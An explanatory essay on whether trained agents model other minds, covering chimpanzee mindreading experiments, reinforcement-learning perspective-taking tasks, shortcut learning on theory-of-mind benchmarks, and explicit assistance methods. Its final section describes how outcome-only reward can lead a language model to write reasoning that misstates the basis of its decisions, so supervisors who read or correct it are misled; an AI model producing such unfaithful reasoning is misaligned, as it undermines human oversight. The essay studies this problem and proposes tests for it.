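Much of the disagreement concerns experiments like one by Hare and colleagues. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment. Two chimpanzees sat in cages facing each other, with food between them. A dominant chimpanzee normally takes any food that both can reach. But when the dominant chimpanzee couldn't see one of the pieces, the subordinate got more food. This suggests that the subordinate took account of what the dominant chimpanzee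 could see.

Povinelli and Vonk raised an objection called the logical problem, which applies to any experiment of this kind. The argument has four steps.

1. The subordinate can't perceive what the dominant sees. It has to work this out from things it can perceive, such as which way the dominant is facing and whether anything blocks its view.
2. To use this conclusion, the subordinate must also expect a dominant that sees food to go after it.
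3. A different animal could connect the same perceptions directly to the same expectation. It would expect a dominant that faces food with nothing in the way to go after it, without having any idea of seeing.
4. The two animals respond to the same perceptions and expect the same behaviour, so they act alike in the experiment.

The subordinate's success therefore can't show whether it reads minds or only behaviour. The philosopher Lurz argues that behaviour-reading can explain the results of every current type of experiment on apes, monkeys, dolphins and crows, according to *Mindreading Animals*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The emergency-call agent raises the same problem. It may infer danger or only respond to broken speech, just as the subordinate may infer what another chimpanzee sees or only respond to the direction that chimpanzee faces. An agent that follows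 a cue rule is like the animal in step 3, and training can reward such a rule just as well as an inference.

Behaviour-reading is a simpler explanation than mind-reading only if there are few connections to learn. *Snipping or Editing?* discusses the philosopher Sober's version of the two hypotheses, in which a mind-reading animal forms beliefs about a dominant animal's behaviour and then about its mind, while a behaviour-reading animal skips the second step. An animal that linked ten cues directly to five responses would need 50 links, but it would need only 15 if it used the cues to estimate a single state and chose its responses from that estimate. The psychologist Whiten proposed treating an attributed mental state as an intervening variable of this kind, and *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* describes his proposal as the closest available to one that both sides could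 accept.

*There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals* (2015) argues that the objection is a version of the theoretician's dilemma, a general sceptical puzzle. Whenever a theory uses something unobservable to connect two observations, a sceptic can leave out the unobservable part and connect the observations directly. Physicists don't have to answer this sceptic before they offer evidence for electrons, and on this view psychologists don't have to either. This is a good reply to a demand for certainty, but with trained networks it is often a real possibility that the network is only following cue rules, because training frequently produces them.

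### Giving a new cue its meaning

Step 4 holds only if the behaviour-reading animal already has the connection it needs. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) explains an experiment, proposed by Heyes, that would prevent this. An animal tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same apart from their colour, but one pair is transparent and the other opaque. It then meets someone wearing one pair. The animal has never observed how others behave in these goggles, so it can't have learned how the colour relates to the wearer's behaviour. If it treats only the wearer of the opaque pair as unable to see, it must be using its own experience.

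Infants seem to pass a version of this test. In a study by Meltzoff and Brooks, 18-month-olds who had worn a trick blindfold that they could see through were more likely to follow a blindfolded adult's gaze than infants who had worn an ordinary one. Chimpanzees had mixed results in a study by Karg and colleagues. The chimpanzees' experience with masks didn't affect whether they followed a person's gaze, but they preferred to steal food from under a lid that they knew was opaque from the experimenter's side. In a later eye-tracking study, great apes who knew that a barrier was opaque were more likely to expect a person behind it to act on a false belief.

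Lonardo and colleagues got a negative result with dogs. They put a transparent screen in one tunnel and an opaque screen in another, and let the dogs look through both. Of the 32 dogs in the first experiment, 23 later went first to the tunnel with the transparent screen when they wanted to watch the experimenter, so as a group they remembered which was which. But they were no more likely to follow the experimenter's gaze when she looked through the transparent screen than through the opaque one. In a second experiment, they didn't prefer to steal a treat that the opaque screen hid from her.

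Even a positive result could be explained by behaviour-reading. An animal might learn that red goggles block things as a wall does, then apply an old rule that others don't go after food on the far side of a wall. Lonardo and colleagues acknowledge that the method has critics, but consider it the best available. Lurz would rather test animals with illusions, where how something looks to another animal differs from how it really is.

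### Goggles for a network

A trained network is in one respect a better subject than a chimpanzee, because experimenters can have a complete record of its training and make sure it has never encountered another agent wearing the goggles. But a network's parameters are usually fixed after training, so during the test it has to learn what the goggles do using only its memory. It also needs experience of its own that resembles the other agent's. The emergency-call agent has never been frightened or short of breath, so it has no such experience to project onto a caller.

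Suppose, though, that in training a hiss on the line sometimes made the agent mishear callers, but callers always heard the agent perfectly. In testing, the hiss sometimes makes callers mishear the agent too. A caller whose answer doesn't fit the question might be confused, which is a sign of danger, or might have misheard. An agent that projected its own difficulty onto the caller would repeat the question when the line hissed. A rule learned from callers' behaviour couldn't produce this, because the hiss never made a caller mishear in training.

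A network would probably fail this test, but the failure would reveal little, because its training never rewarded it for using its own experience to infer what others experience. Experimenters could add that reward by training agents with hundreds of different-looking barriers, letting an agent try looking through each one before it meets a competitor behind it. The agent might then learn that a barrier that blocked its own view also blocks a competitor's. Success with another barrier would then be unsurprising, so a better test would use a different kind of obstruction, such as darkness.

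*A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* describes a blindfold test for robots that learned from their own experience whether they could see through the blindfold. But the robots' designers built the system to model theory of mind, so the test can't show whether training on task reward alone would produce that ability.

### Learning to avoid watched food

Labash and colleagues turned the chimpanzee experiment into a training task. At the start of each episode, a subordinate agent, a dominant agent and a piece of food appear on a grid. The subordinate gains 1,000 points if it eats food that the dominant can't see, and loses 1,000 if it eats food that the dominant can see. It also loses 0.1 points at each step, and the episode ends after 100 steps if it hasn't eaten. Only the subordinate learns, and its network includes an LSTM because the food and the dominant can drop out of its view when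 it turns.

The best agent saw the grid from its own position and chose moves relative to the direction it was facing, such as forward or left. It ate the food in 93% of the episodes where the dominant couldn't see it, and avoided it in 99% of those where the dominant could. Another agent had the same view but had to move by compass directions, and it ate only 33% of the safe food. It had no direct information about which way it was facing, so it may have distinguished safe food from watched food but been unable to steer towards it. Good avoidance scores are also easy to get, since an agent that never moved would avoid all the watched food.

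The task requires less than the chimpanzee experiment. The dominant has a 180-degree field of view and there are no obstacles, so whether it can see the food depends only on whether the food is in front of it. An agent needs only four rules, one for each direction the dominant can face. If the dominant faces north, for example, food to its north is dangerous. Labash and colleagues accept that their agents used simple cues and probably didn't reconstruct the dominant's view.

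The dominant also never reacts to anything. The designers calculated the reward from its field of view, so training would have been identical if they had replaced it with a lamp that spoiled any food it lit. Nothing in the task encourages the agent to treat the dominant as something that sees.

The test also required little generalisation. The researchers tested the agents on every possible starting layout, about 26,400 for the best agent. Training lasted 20 million steps, or at least 200,000 episodes, so that agent had probably seen nearly all of them. Chimpanzees, by contrast, had no training on the task. Psychologists use "level 1" for knowing whether somebody can see an object and "level 2" for knowing how it looks to them. Labash and colleagues propose "level 0" for agents that achieve level 1 behaviour only after extensive training on the same task.

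They suggest later tasks in which the agent must consider whether the dominant saw the food earlier. The four rules would then fail, because a dominant facing away might still remember the food. To succeed, the agent would have to track what the dominant knows separately from what the dominant can currently see.

### Crossing tears with danger

A behavioural test is more informative if it includes combinations of cue and state that were rare in training, where a rule that usually worked would fail. Experimenters could test the emergency-call agent on all four combinations of crying or calm speech with serious or minor trouble.

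Suppose 90% of training calls are matched: callers in serious trouble cry and callers with minor trouble are calm. There are also three quieter signs of serious trouble: the caller runs out of breath mid-sentence, loses track of the question, or can't say what day it is. Each occurs in 80% of serious calls and 20% of minor ones, independently of the others and of the crying. As before, 20% of callers are in danger, and with the original payoffs the agent should dispatch an ambulance when the odds of danger pass 0.4.

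Crying multiplies the odds by 9, and calm speech divides them by 9. Each quiet sign multiplies them by 4, and its absence divides them by 4. For a crying caller with one quiet sign, the odds are

$$0.25\times 9\times 4\times\tfrac14\times\tfrac14\approx 0.56$$

so the agent should dispatch. For a calm caller with two signs, they are only 0.11. An agent that estimates danger correctly will therefore dispatch to a crying caller with at least one sign, but to a calm caller only if all three are present. The table compares how often it would send an ambulance with the predictions of two simpler rules.

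| Call | Dispatch if crying | Dispatch if two or more quiet signs | Estimate danger from everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crying, serious | 100% | 90% | 99% |
| Calm, serious (mismatched) | 0% | 90% | 51% |
| Crying, minor (mismatched) | 100% | 10% | 49% |
| Calm, minor | 0% | 10% | 1% |

In training, the simpler rules score 9.48 and 9.46 points a call, and the full estimate scores 9.71. These differences are so small that training might produce any of the three. The differences are large on mismatched calls, and 50 calls of each kind would easily distinguish the three.

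The agent that estimates danger makes the right decision in only about half of the mismatched calls, while the agent that ignores crying does so in 90% of them. Crying was strong evidence in training, so an agent that learned from those calls should give it weight. Experimenters who looked only for high accuracy on mismatched calls would pick the wrong agent. They should calculate in advance what an agent with this training ought to do, and compare that prediction with the full pattern of its decisions.

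Researchers should also check first that the agent can detect the quiet signs. An agent that doesn't hear breathlessness will follow the crying, but this doesn't show whether it would have combined the two if it had detected both. Lonardo and colleagues took a similar precaution when they excluded five dogs that never looked through the transparent screen.

### When a longer rule fits

If the agent's decisions matched the last column perfectly, they would also match the rule "dispatch if a crying caller shows any quiet sign or a calm caller shows all three" for every combination of signs in the experiment. This rule is longer, but it still contains no estimate of danger, so the same logical problem remains.

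A further test could use Whiten's idea that one estimate should connect many cues to many decisions. Suppose the agent has already learned when to ring callers back. Experimenters then train it further with a new sign, a faint whistle in the breath that is common in serious calls. During this training it can only dispatch an ambulance or ask questions. Afterwards, they restore the option of ringing back and play calls with the whistle.

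If the agent has a separate rule for each decision, the whistle should not affect whether it rings back. If both decisions depend on one estimate of danger, and the agent has learned to connect the whistle to that estimate, it should ring back more often when there is a whistle. But the shared estimate might track only whether the caller needs an ambulance. To check this, the experimenters could include callers who are already at a hospital entrance. An ambulance is useless to them, but if they are in danger, the agent should stay on the line until somebody reaches them.

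A longer rule could still fit all of these results, but the experimenters know every call the agent has trained on, so they can ask how it could have learned that rule. No reward ever linked the whistle to ringing back. Researchers who work with animals can seldom rule out past learning as firmly. A negative result would be less conclusive, because the extra training might have connected the whistle directly to dispatching, even in an agent that also had an estimate of danger. An intervention on the agent's memory could help determine whether this had happened.

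### Shortcuts in theory-of-mind training

Language models provide evidence of how readily training produces cue rules. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined eight sets of theory-of-mind questions. They had a language model propose simple rules that might give the right answers, then tested each rule on other questions from the same set. They also checked whether right answers were associated with superficial features such as answer length. They found serious shortcuts in four of the eight sets.

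Hi-ToM, a set of stories in which people move objects and leave rooms, was the most vulnerable to a shortcut. A typical question might be where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carl thinks the beans are. The shortcut is to ignore Ben and Carl and name where the beans were when Anna left. This rule gets 95% of all the questions right, and 99% of those with three or four levels of belief.

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on theory-of-mind questions. They rewarded it mainly for correct answers. This differs from training on task reward alone, because the answers are labels of mental states. They trained one version on Hi-ToM questions with up to three levels of belief.

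| Levels of belief | Before training, with step-by-step reasoning | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| 2 | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 (not in training) | 34.2% | 94.2% |

The model did better on questions with four levels than on questions with one. A model that had learned to track beliefs should find four levels harder. The result makes sense if the model had learned the shortcut, which works best on the questions with the most levels. Without the other rows for comparison, the last row would look like impressive generalisation.

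The improvement didn't carry over to other kinds of question. Sarangi and Salam trained versions of the model on every combination of three sets and tested them on a fourth, OpenToM. These versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model. Training on one set sometimes reduced accuracy on another, in the worst case from 27% to 14.5%.

The title of their paper attributes the failure to small models, but the questions may be a bigger cause. All three training sets are among the four that Zhong and colleagues found to have shortcuts. When Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement with written reasoning to train the same model on OpenToM, where they had found no shortcuts, its accuracy on that set rose from 46% to 89%. Training on example answers raised it to 83%, and reinforcement without written reasoning to 79%. They also report that reinforcement with written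 reasoning generalised better to unfamiliar settings than training on examples.

A dataset with no known shortcuts may still contain undiscovered ones. Zhong and colleagues estimate that language models find about 80% of simple shortcuts. As evidence that shortcuts harm generalisation, they report that the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 44% to about 35% after training on one flawed dataset. But a model could score 95% on Hi-ToM with a shortcut, so the drop shows that the model hadn't learned that shortcut, and is weaker evidence that its reasoning got worse.

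If a model can earn a reward for correct answers about people's beliefs without tracking those beliefs, a task reward that depends on beliefs only indirectly does no more to ensure that an agent tracks them.

### Answering questions and acting on the answers

Researchers could also test a language model that handles emergency calls by asking it whether the caller is frightened. In their critique of theory-of-mind benchmarks, Riemer and colleagues call success on such questions literal theory of mind. They distinguish it from functional theory of mind, which is acting well given what others think and want. An agent trained from scratch on task reward may be unable to answer questions, in which case only functional tests apply to it. Researchers can give a language model both kinds of test and compare the results.

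*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 tasks in simulated homes. Each agent has private information, can enter only some rooms, and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only its partner can reach the cabinet. The researchers scored whether the agents achieved the physical goal, and at the end asked each agent what another agent knew. They kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information, so failures were unlikely to come from trouble with opening doors or finding objects.

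The headline result is that on the hard tasks, none of seven models achieved the goal in all three attempts at any task, but the models answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. This compares success in all three attempts at the goal with average success on the questions. The table gives the average success percentage for both.

| Model | Standard tasks: goal achieved | Standard tasks: question answered | Hard tasks: goal achieved | Hard tasks: question answered |
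|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

On the hard tasks, every model was much better at answering questions than at acting. But on the standard tasks, both Gemini models acted successfully more often than they answered correctly. The researchers generated the hard tasks from examples that were mostly tasks models had failed to complete, which selects for difficulty in acting and probably explains part of the reversal. All seven models also answered more questions correctly on the hard tasks, so the questions there may have been easier. The results for the last three models are less reliable because some runs were missing and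 counted as failures.

The gap may also be wider because the questions come at the end of an episode, when an agent may have learned things it needed much earlier. In one failure, an agent sent its partners the number of the right cabinet only after they had put the object in the wrong place. Juneja and colleagues attributed 37 of the 40 failures they examined to breakdowns like this, in which agents withheld information, sent it to the wrong partner or forgot what a partner could do.

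The experiment shows that performance at answering and at acting can differ, but not that models are generally better at answering. Labash and colleagues found a similar difference in much smaller networks. When they trained a network only to judge whether the dominant could see the food, it learned faster from a fixed map of the grid than from the agent's own viewpoint. When an agent had to fetch the food, its own viewpoint worked better, provided its moves were also defined relative to the direction it was facing. An emergency-call agent might likewise describe a caller's fear accurately but fail to send an ambulance, or send one at the right moment but describe the caller wrongly.

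Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish matching the answers people give from matching the computation that produces them. The Hi-ToM shortcut gets almost all the answers right without any of the nested reasoning that the questions were supposed to require. Matching people isn't always the right standard for the emergency-call agent, because an agent that reproduced human dispatchers' decisions exactly would miss the same calm callers in danger that they do.

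## How systems built to model people differ

The designers of the emergency-call agent could build in a method for understanding callers instead of relying on reward to teach it one. They could list what a caller might need, specify how people with each need tend to behave, and have the agent calculate which need best explains what it hears. Designers have built many systems for assistance and games in a similar way, and some have compared them directly with agents trained only on task reward.

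### Two meanings of "explicit"

Researchers use the word "explicit" in two senses. So far it has meant that designers build the modelling of people into a system. It can also mean that information about a person is easy to decode from a trained network. Such information can be easy to decode even if nobody designed the agent to model people, just as the blind navigators kept an easily decoded record of collisions without being trained to. An auxiliary objective also doesn't guarantee that a particular mental state will be easy to decode, since a network might predict a person's next action without separately estimating the goal behind it.

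Papers mix these meanings of "implicit" and "explicit". Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a recurrent agent trained only on reward an implicit modeller, and call their own agent explicit because it also learns to predict its partner's actions and observations. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call a network trained to predict another agent's actions "implicit" because it doesn't output that agent's goal. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, use both words for one system, which learned "implicitly" that others can hold false beliefs when it predicted their behaviour, and output those beliefs "explicitly" once it had learned to predict the beliefs themselves. It is clearer to keep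 "explicit" for the design and to call easily decoded information "readable".

### Working backwards from actions

Planning starts with a goal and finds actions that achieve it. Bayesian inverse planning goes the other way, from a person's actions to the goal or need that would explain them:

$$P(z\mid a_{1:t},s_{1:t})\propto P(z)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi(a_i\mid s_i,z)$$

Here $z$ is the person's need, $a_i$ is what they do in situation $s_i$, and $\pi$ is the designers' model of how people with that need behave.

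Suppose a caller needs either urgent treatment or reassurance, and the two are equally likely. At each turn she either describes her pain or asks whether it is normal. A common assumption is that people choose an action with a probability proportional to $e^{v}$, where $v$ is the action's value to them, so they usually choose the best action but sometimes don't. Let describing the pain be worth 2 to a caller who needs treatment and 0 to one who needs reassurance, and let asking whether it is normal have the opposite values. The first kind of caller then describes the pain 88% of the time and the second kind 12%, so a description is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times likelier from someone who needs treatment. If she describes the pain twice, the odds that she needs treatment are

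$$\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times e^2\times e^2=e^4\approx 54.6$$

which is a probability of 0.98.

This calculation needs no training, but it requires a list of possible needs, their prior probabilities and a model of how people behave, none of which task reward supplies.

### When the person knows the agent is learning

Inverse reinforcement learning uses similar reasoning to infer a person's whole reward function from their behaviour. It usually assumes that the person acts as they would if no robot were trying to learn from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) replaces this assumption with a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$. The reward depends on the situation $s$, the person's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$, and $\theta$, which represents what the person wants and is known only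 to them.

One of their examples shows why the person may want to behave differently in this game. She makes two items in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips. A robot that expects this and started with every value of $\theta$ equally likely learns only that $\theta$ is above 0.5, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but she can show the robot that she is nearly indifferent. It can then make 50 of each, worth 50.

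Neither player earns anything for teaching or learning itself, so this game gives the robot much the same incentive as the shared reward in the fruit-collecting task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot's actions depend only on the current situation and its belief about $\theta$. The modelling becomes explicit when designers give the robot a set of possible values of $\theta$, a prior, and a procedure for updating its belief.

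The person's signals work only if the robot interprets them as she intends. In a cooking example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a person waits instead of picking up an ingredient, and the robot concludes that she doesn't want soup, because otherwise she would have taken the tomatoes. But inaction may not be a deliberate signal. For example, an emergency caller who says nothing may be unable to breathe.

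### Learning to predict someone else

Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted a system to learn its model of others instead of being given one by its designers. They trained an observer that takes no part in the task. One of its networks summarises how an agent behaved in past episodes, another summarises the current episode, and a third predicts what the agent will do next. The observer therefore has modules dedicated to modelling other agents, and it is trained to predict their recorded behaviour.

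In the first experiment, the observed agents moved around a grid at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for five actions. In one population, most agents strongly favoured a single action, and in another they spread their choices more evenly. After seeing an agent go left once, an ideal observer would put the chance of it going left again at 96% in the first population and 25% in the second. The trained observers came close to this ideal on the population they had trained on, but predicted less well on the other. An observer trained on a mixture of the two could learn which kind of agent it was watching. A learned model of people can therefore also contain wrong assumptions, which come from its training data rather than its designers. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends this design to teams.

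Raileanu and colleagues build less into their agent. Its network takes as input the situation, the agent's own goal and a guess about the other player's goal. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position and adjusts the guess to make that player's last action more likely. This method requires a list of possible goals and assumes that the other player would act as the agent would, much like Premack and Woodruff's empathy view. It needs no labels, and the network is still trained on task reward.

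In one game, two players each have a secret colour and collect coins that come in three colours. Both players gain from coins in either player's colour and lose from coins in the third. A recurrent agent trained only on reward collected as many coins of the third colour as of its partner's. Two agents that also learned to predict their partner's actions did the same, even though their predictions were right about half the time. The agent that modelled its partner on itself collected significantly more coins of its partner's colour.

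The reward-only agent failed to infer its partner's colour, even though the game seems to meet the conditions for implicit modelling: the colour varied, knowing it was useful, and the agent had a memory. The evidence was also available early enough. When the self-modelling agent identified the colour correctly, it did so within five steps 80% of the time. In another game, where one player has to hold a door open for the other, the self-modelling agent's lead over the action predictors was smaller.

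Papoudakis and colleagues use an auxiliary objective to train the agent's network to reconstruct its partner's observations and actions from the agent's own. In one of their games, each player must reach the landmark of its own colour but can see only the other player's colour. The agent sends messages and observes how its partner reacts. After ten steps, a decoder could recover the agent's own colour from its internal summary of the game more than 90% of the time. In one episode, the agent first inferred that it was blue and headed for the blue landmark, then changed course when further reactions showed that it was red.

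The researchers also trained a recurrent agent without the auxiliary objective, and one that could see its partner's data even while playing. In all three games, the agent with the auxiliary objective earned returns closer to the better-informed agent's than the agent without it did. However, the objective supplied information as well as an incentive, because the partner's observations included the agent's colour. The variant that had to predict only the agent's own observations and actions earned the lowest returns of all those tested. The main comparison used the same ten partner policies as training, so it doesn't show how well the model would work with unfamiliar partners.

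Different prediction targets help in different tasks. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a method that predicts future states of the game. The method was among the best in a food-gathering game, but in one version of a pursuit game it did worse than an agent that didn't model its opponents. That agent had no memory, so these comparisons provide little evidence about implicit modelling.

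Another of their results, more relevant here, comes from a network trained only to predict the agent's own future reward. A linear probe on that network could identify the agent's opponent well above chance, and better than a probe on an untrained network of the same design. The training target contained nothing about opponents, but different opponents led to different rewards.

### Rewarding a good explanation

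Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a language model to propose hypotheses about what a person wants. For each hypothesis $m_i$, the model also states a probability $q_i$, and it earns

$$R=\sum_i q_i\log\big[P(a_{1:t}\mid m_i,s_{1:t})\,P(m_i)\big]-\sum_i q_i\log q_i$$

The first sum is higher when the model gives more probability to hypotheses that were plausible at the start and make the person's actions likely. The second term is higher when the model spreads its probabilities more evenly. Their total is highest for the answer that Bayes' rule gives. For the caller who described her pain twice, giving 98% to treatment and 2% to reassurance scores −0.93, certainty about treatment scores −0.95 and an even split scores −2.25. Before she has said anything, an even split scores 0 and certainty scores −0.69.

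This training doesn't require labels of the person's mental state, but it is very different from training on task reward because the score depends directly on how well the model explains the person's actions. It also requires an estimate of how likely those actions are under each hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues used a planner to estimate this in a simple grid and a language model in simulated homes. In the homes, a language model also judged whether each goal was plausible. Without that check, a model could get a high score by including every object in the person's goal, which would make almost any action look likely.

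A separate planner then used the hypotheses to help the person, for example by fetching plates. In the homes, a trained model with 4 billion parameters made tasks 19.1% faster, compared with 2.3% before training. The speedup fell to 10.3% when the model proposed a single hypothesis and to 5.2% without the term that rewards spreading probabilities. In the grid, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speedup. Their guesses kept changing, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up.

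In a study with 12 human participants, tasks went 19.7% faster with the trained model and 23.4% faster with Gemini-3-Flash. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real one. Zhang and colleagues didn't train the same model on task speed alone, so their results can't show how much of the improvement required rewarding the hypotheses.

### Helping to build an unseen house

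Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) compared explicit modelling with task reward in *AssistanceZero*. In a version of the building game Minecraft, a person can see the plan of a house but the assistant can't. The person and the assistant both gain a point for each correct change to the blocks and lose a point for each wrong one. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans, compared with two possible targets in the fruit-collecting task. The researchers first trained assistants with a simulated person and tested them on new houses.

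| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Simulated person's building actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 200 |
| Recurrent, shared reward only | 0.0% | 203 |
| Without memory, shared reward only | 2.2% | 200 |
| Without memory, rewarded for its own actions | 3.5% | 200 |
| The same, with an auxiliary objective for placing correct blocks | 7.2% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 |

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the reward was too noisy for an agent to learn to predict the person's plan and act on its predictions at the same time. Early in training, most of the blocks the agent places are wrong, so it learns to place almost none. It then has little chance to discover that watching the person would help.

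AssistanceZero separates predicting what the person will do from choosing how to help. Its recurrent network learns to predict the person's plan and next action, and it receives the true plan during training as the correct answer for the first prediction. A search procedure uses both predictions to simulate sequences of actions, and the network learns to choose the actions that the search selects. Since the method adds both goal labels and search, the comparison can't show how much each contributes. But it is strong evidence that a reward sufficient for an assistant to learn to distinguish two kinds of fruit may not be enough for it to learn anything useful about a complicated goal.

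Real people also needed significantly fewer building actions with this assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. When a person removed one or two wrong blocks, this assistant often removed the others.

### Reading, reusing and correcting the estimate

When a system calculates a probability for each need and plans from those probabilities, a supervisor can see why it is about to end a call and can change the probabilities. MindZero allows this because it separates its hypotheses from its planner. AssistanceZero is a less clear case, because it performed just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search during testing and let the network choose actions directly. In that version, the predicted plan and the chosen action are separate outputs of one network, so correcting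 the predicted plan would leave the action unchanged. An estimate that designers deliberately build into a system may therefore not determine its behaviour.

Separating the estimate from the decision also makes the estimate easier to reuse. After three hesitations, the emergency-call agent should put the chance of danger at 30%, just above its 29% threshold for sending an ambulance. If a shortage of ambulances cuts the reward for sending one unnecessarily from 6 points to 2, the threshold rises to 44%. An explicit system can recalculate the threshold and ask more questions instead. An agent trained on the old rewards would keep sending ambulances until it had more training, unless its designers had already varied the payoffs during training and given them to it as input. But the explicit system can reuse only what its designers listed, so probabilities of medical needs are little help with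 a caller who is reporting a fire.

Designers can also list the wrong possibilities. Suppose a caller who needs urgent treatment plays down her symptoms and twice asks whether her pain is normal. The earlier calculation gives her a 1.8% chance of needing treatment. Designers could add a third possibility, people who need treatment but behave like those who need reassurance. If 10% of callers are like this and another 40% need treatment and act like it, the chance rises to 18%. If ringing back is worthwhile at 5%, the agent should now ring her back. An agent trained on reward could learn to ring such callers back without designers anticipating them, but only if they appeared in training and the reward reflected what happened to them.

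An assistant trained only on reward still depends on assumptions about human behaviour if it trains with simulated people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several simulated builders with human participants, who completed 80% of a house in ten minutes. A builder trained only to maximise reward completed 99%, and one that imitated recorded players completed 41%. A builder that combined imitation with planning completed 75%, and they used it to train their final assistant. The recordings covered only 18 games by five people, so even this builder represents a narrow range of human behaviour.

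Explicit methods need more from their designers and often more computation. Inverse planning must compute what a person would do under every hypothesis, which can be too slow for live assistance. MindZero does this computation during training, and afterwards needs about as much as the original model. The method of Raileanu and colleagues takes longer to train than competing methods because it repeats its inference at every step. Some methods also need data that can be recorded in a simulator, such as exactly what a partner sees, but real people can't provide it. For example, nobody can record everything a caller sees or believes.

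Training on reward alone needs none of this, but the coin and building games show that it can fail even when inferring people's mental states would increase the reward. Neither approach has a general guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that finding the best pair of strategies is computationally intractable in general, and that earlier algorithms, including AssistanceZero, perform well in experiments but have not been proven to learn to play optimally.

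### When a model writes "the caller sounds frightened"

If the emergency-call agent is a language model that reasons in writing, it might write "the caller sounds frightened" before sending an ambulance. This is still implicit modelling by design, because the reward depends only on the outcome of the call, not on describing the caller. But people can read the estimate directly, at least if the sentence means what it appears to mean.

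Task reward does little to make the sentence true. In this kind of training, each word the model writes is an action, so a good outcome makes all the preceding text more likely, including any false statements. If writing "frightened" tends to lead the model to send an ambulance, training can make the model more likely to write the word whenever an ambulance is needed. If, as before, half of callers are terrified whether or not they are in danger, a model that wrote the sentence for exactly the callers in danger would be wrong about their fear half the time but could still earn the maximum reward. In MindZero, by contrast, a false claim that a caller is frightened should lower the reward if it makes her calm answers seem unlikely.

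The model might have written such sentences before reinforcement learning too, so experimenters should also test a copy from before that training. They could compare both copies' sentences with independent ratings of the callers' fear, using callers in equal medical danger so that neither copy can score well by tracking danger alone. They could then change "frightened" to "calm" in the model's reasoning, leave the call unchanged, and see whether the model still sends the ambulance.

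If the sentences are accurate but changing them has no effect, the model can detect fear but probably bases its decision on something else. If they are inaccurate but changing them stops the ambulance, the model is using "frightened" to mean "in danger". A supervisor who saw that the caller was calm and corrected the sentence would then leave a patient in danger without an ambulance.
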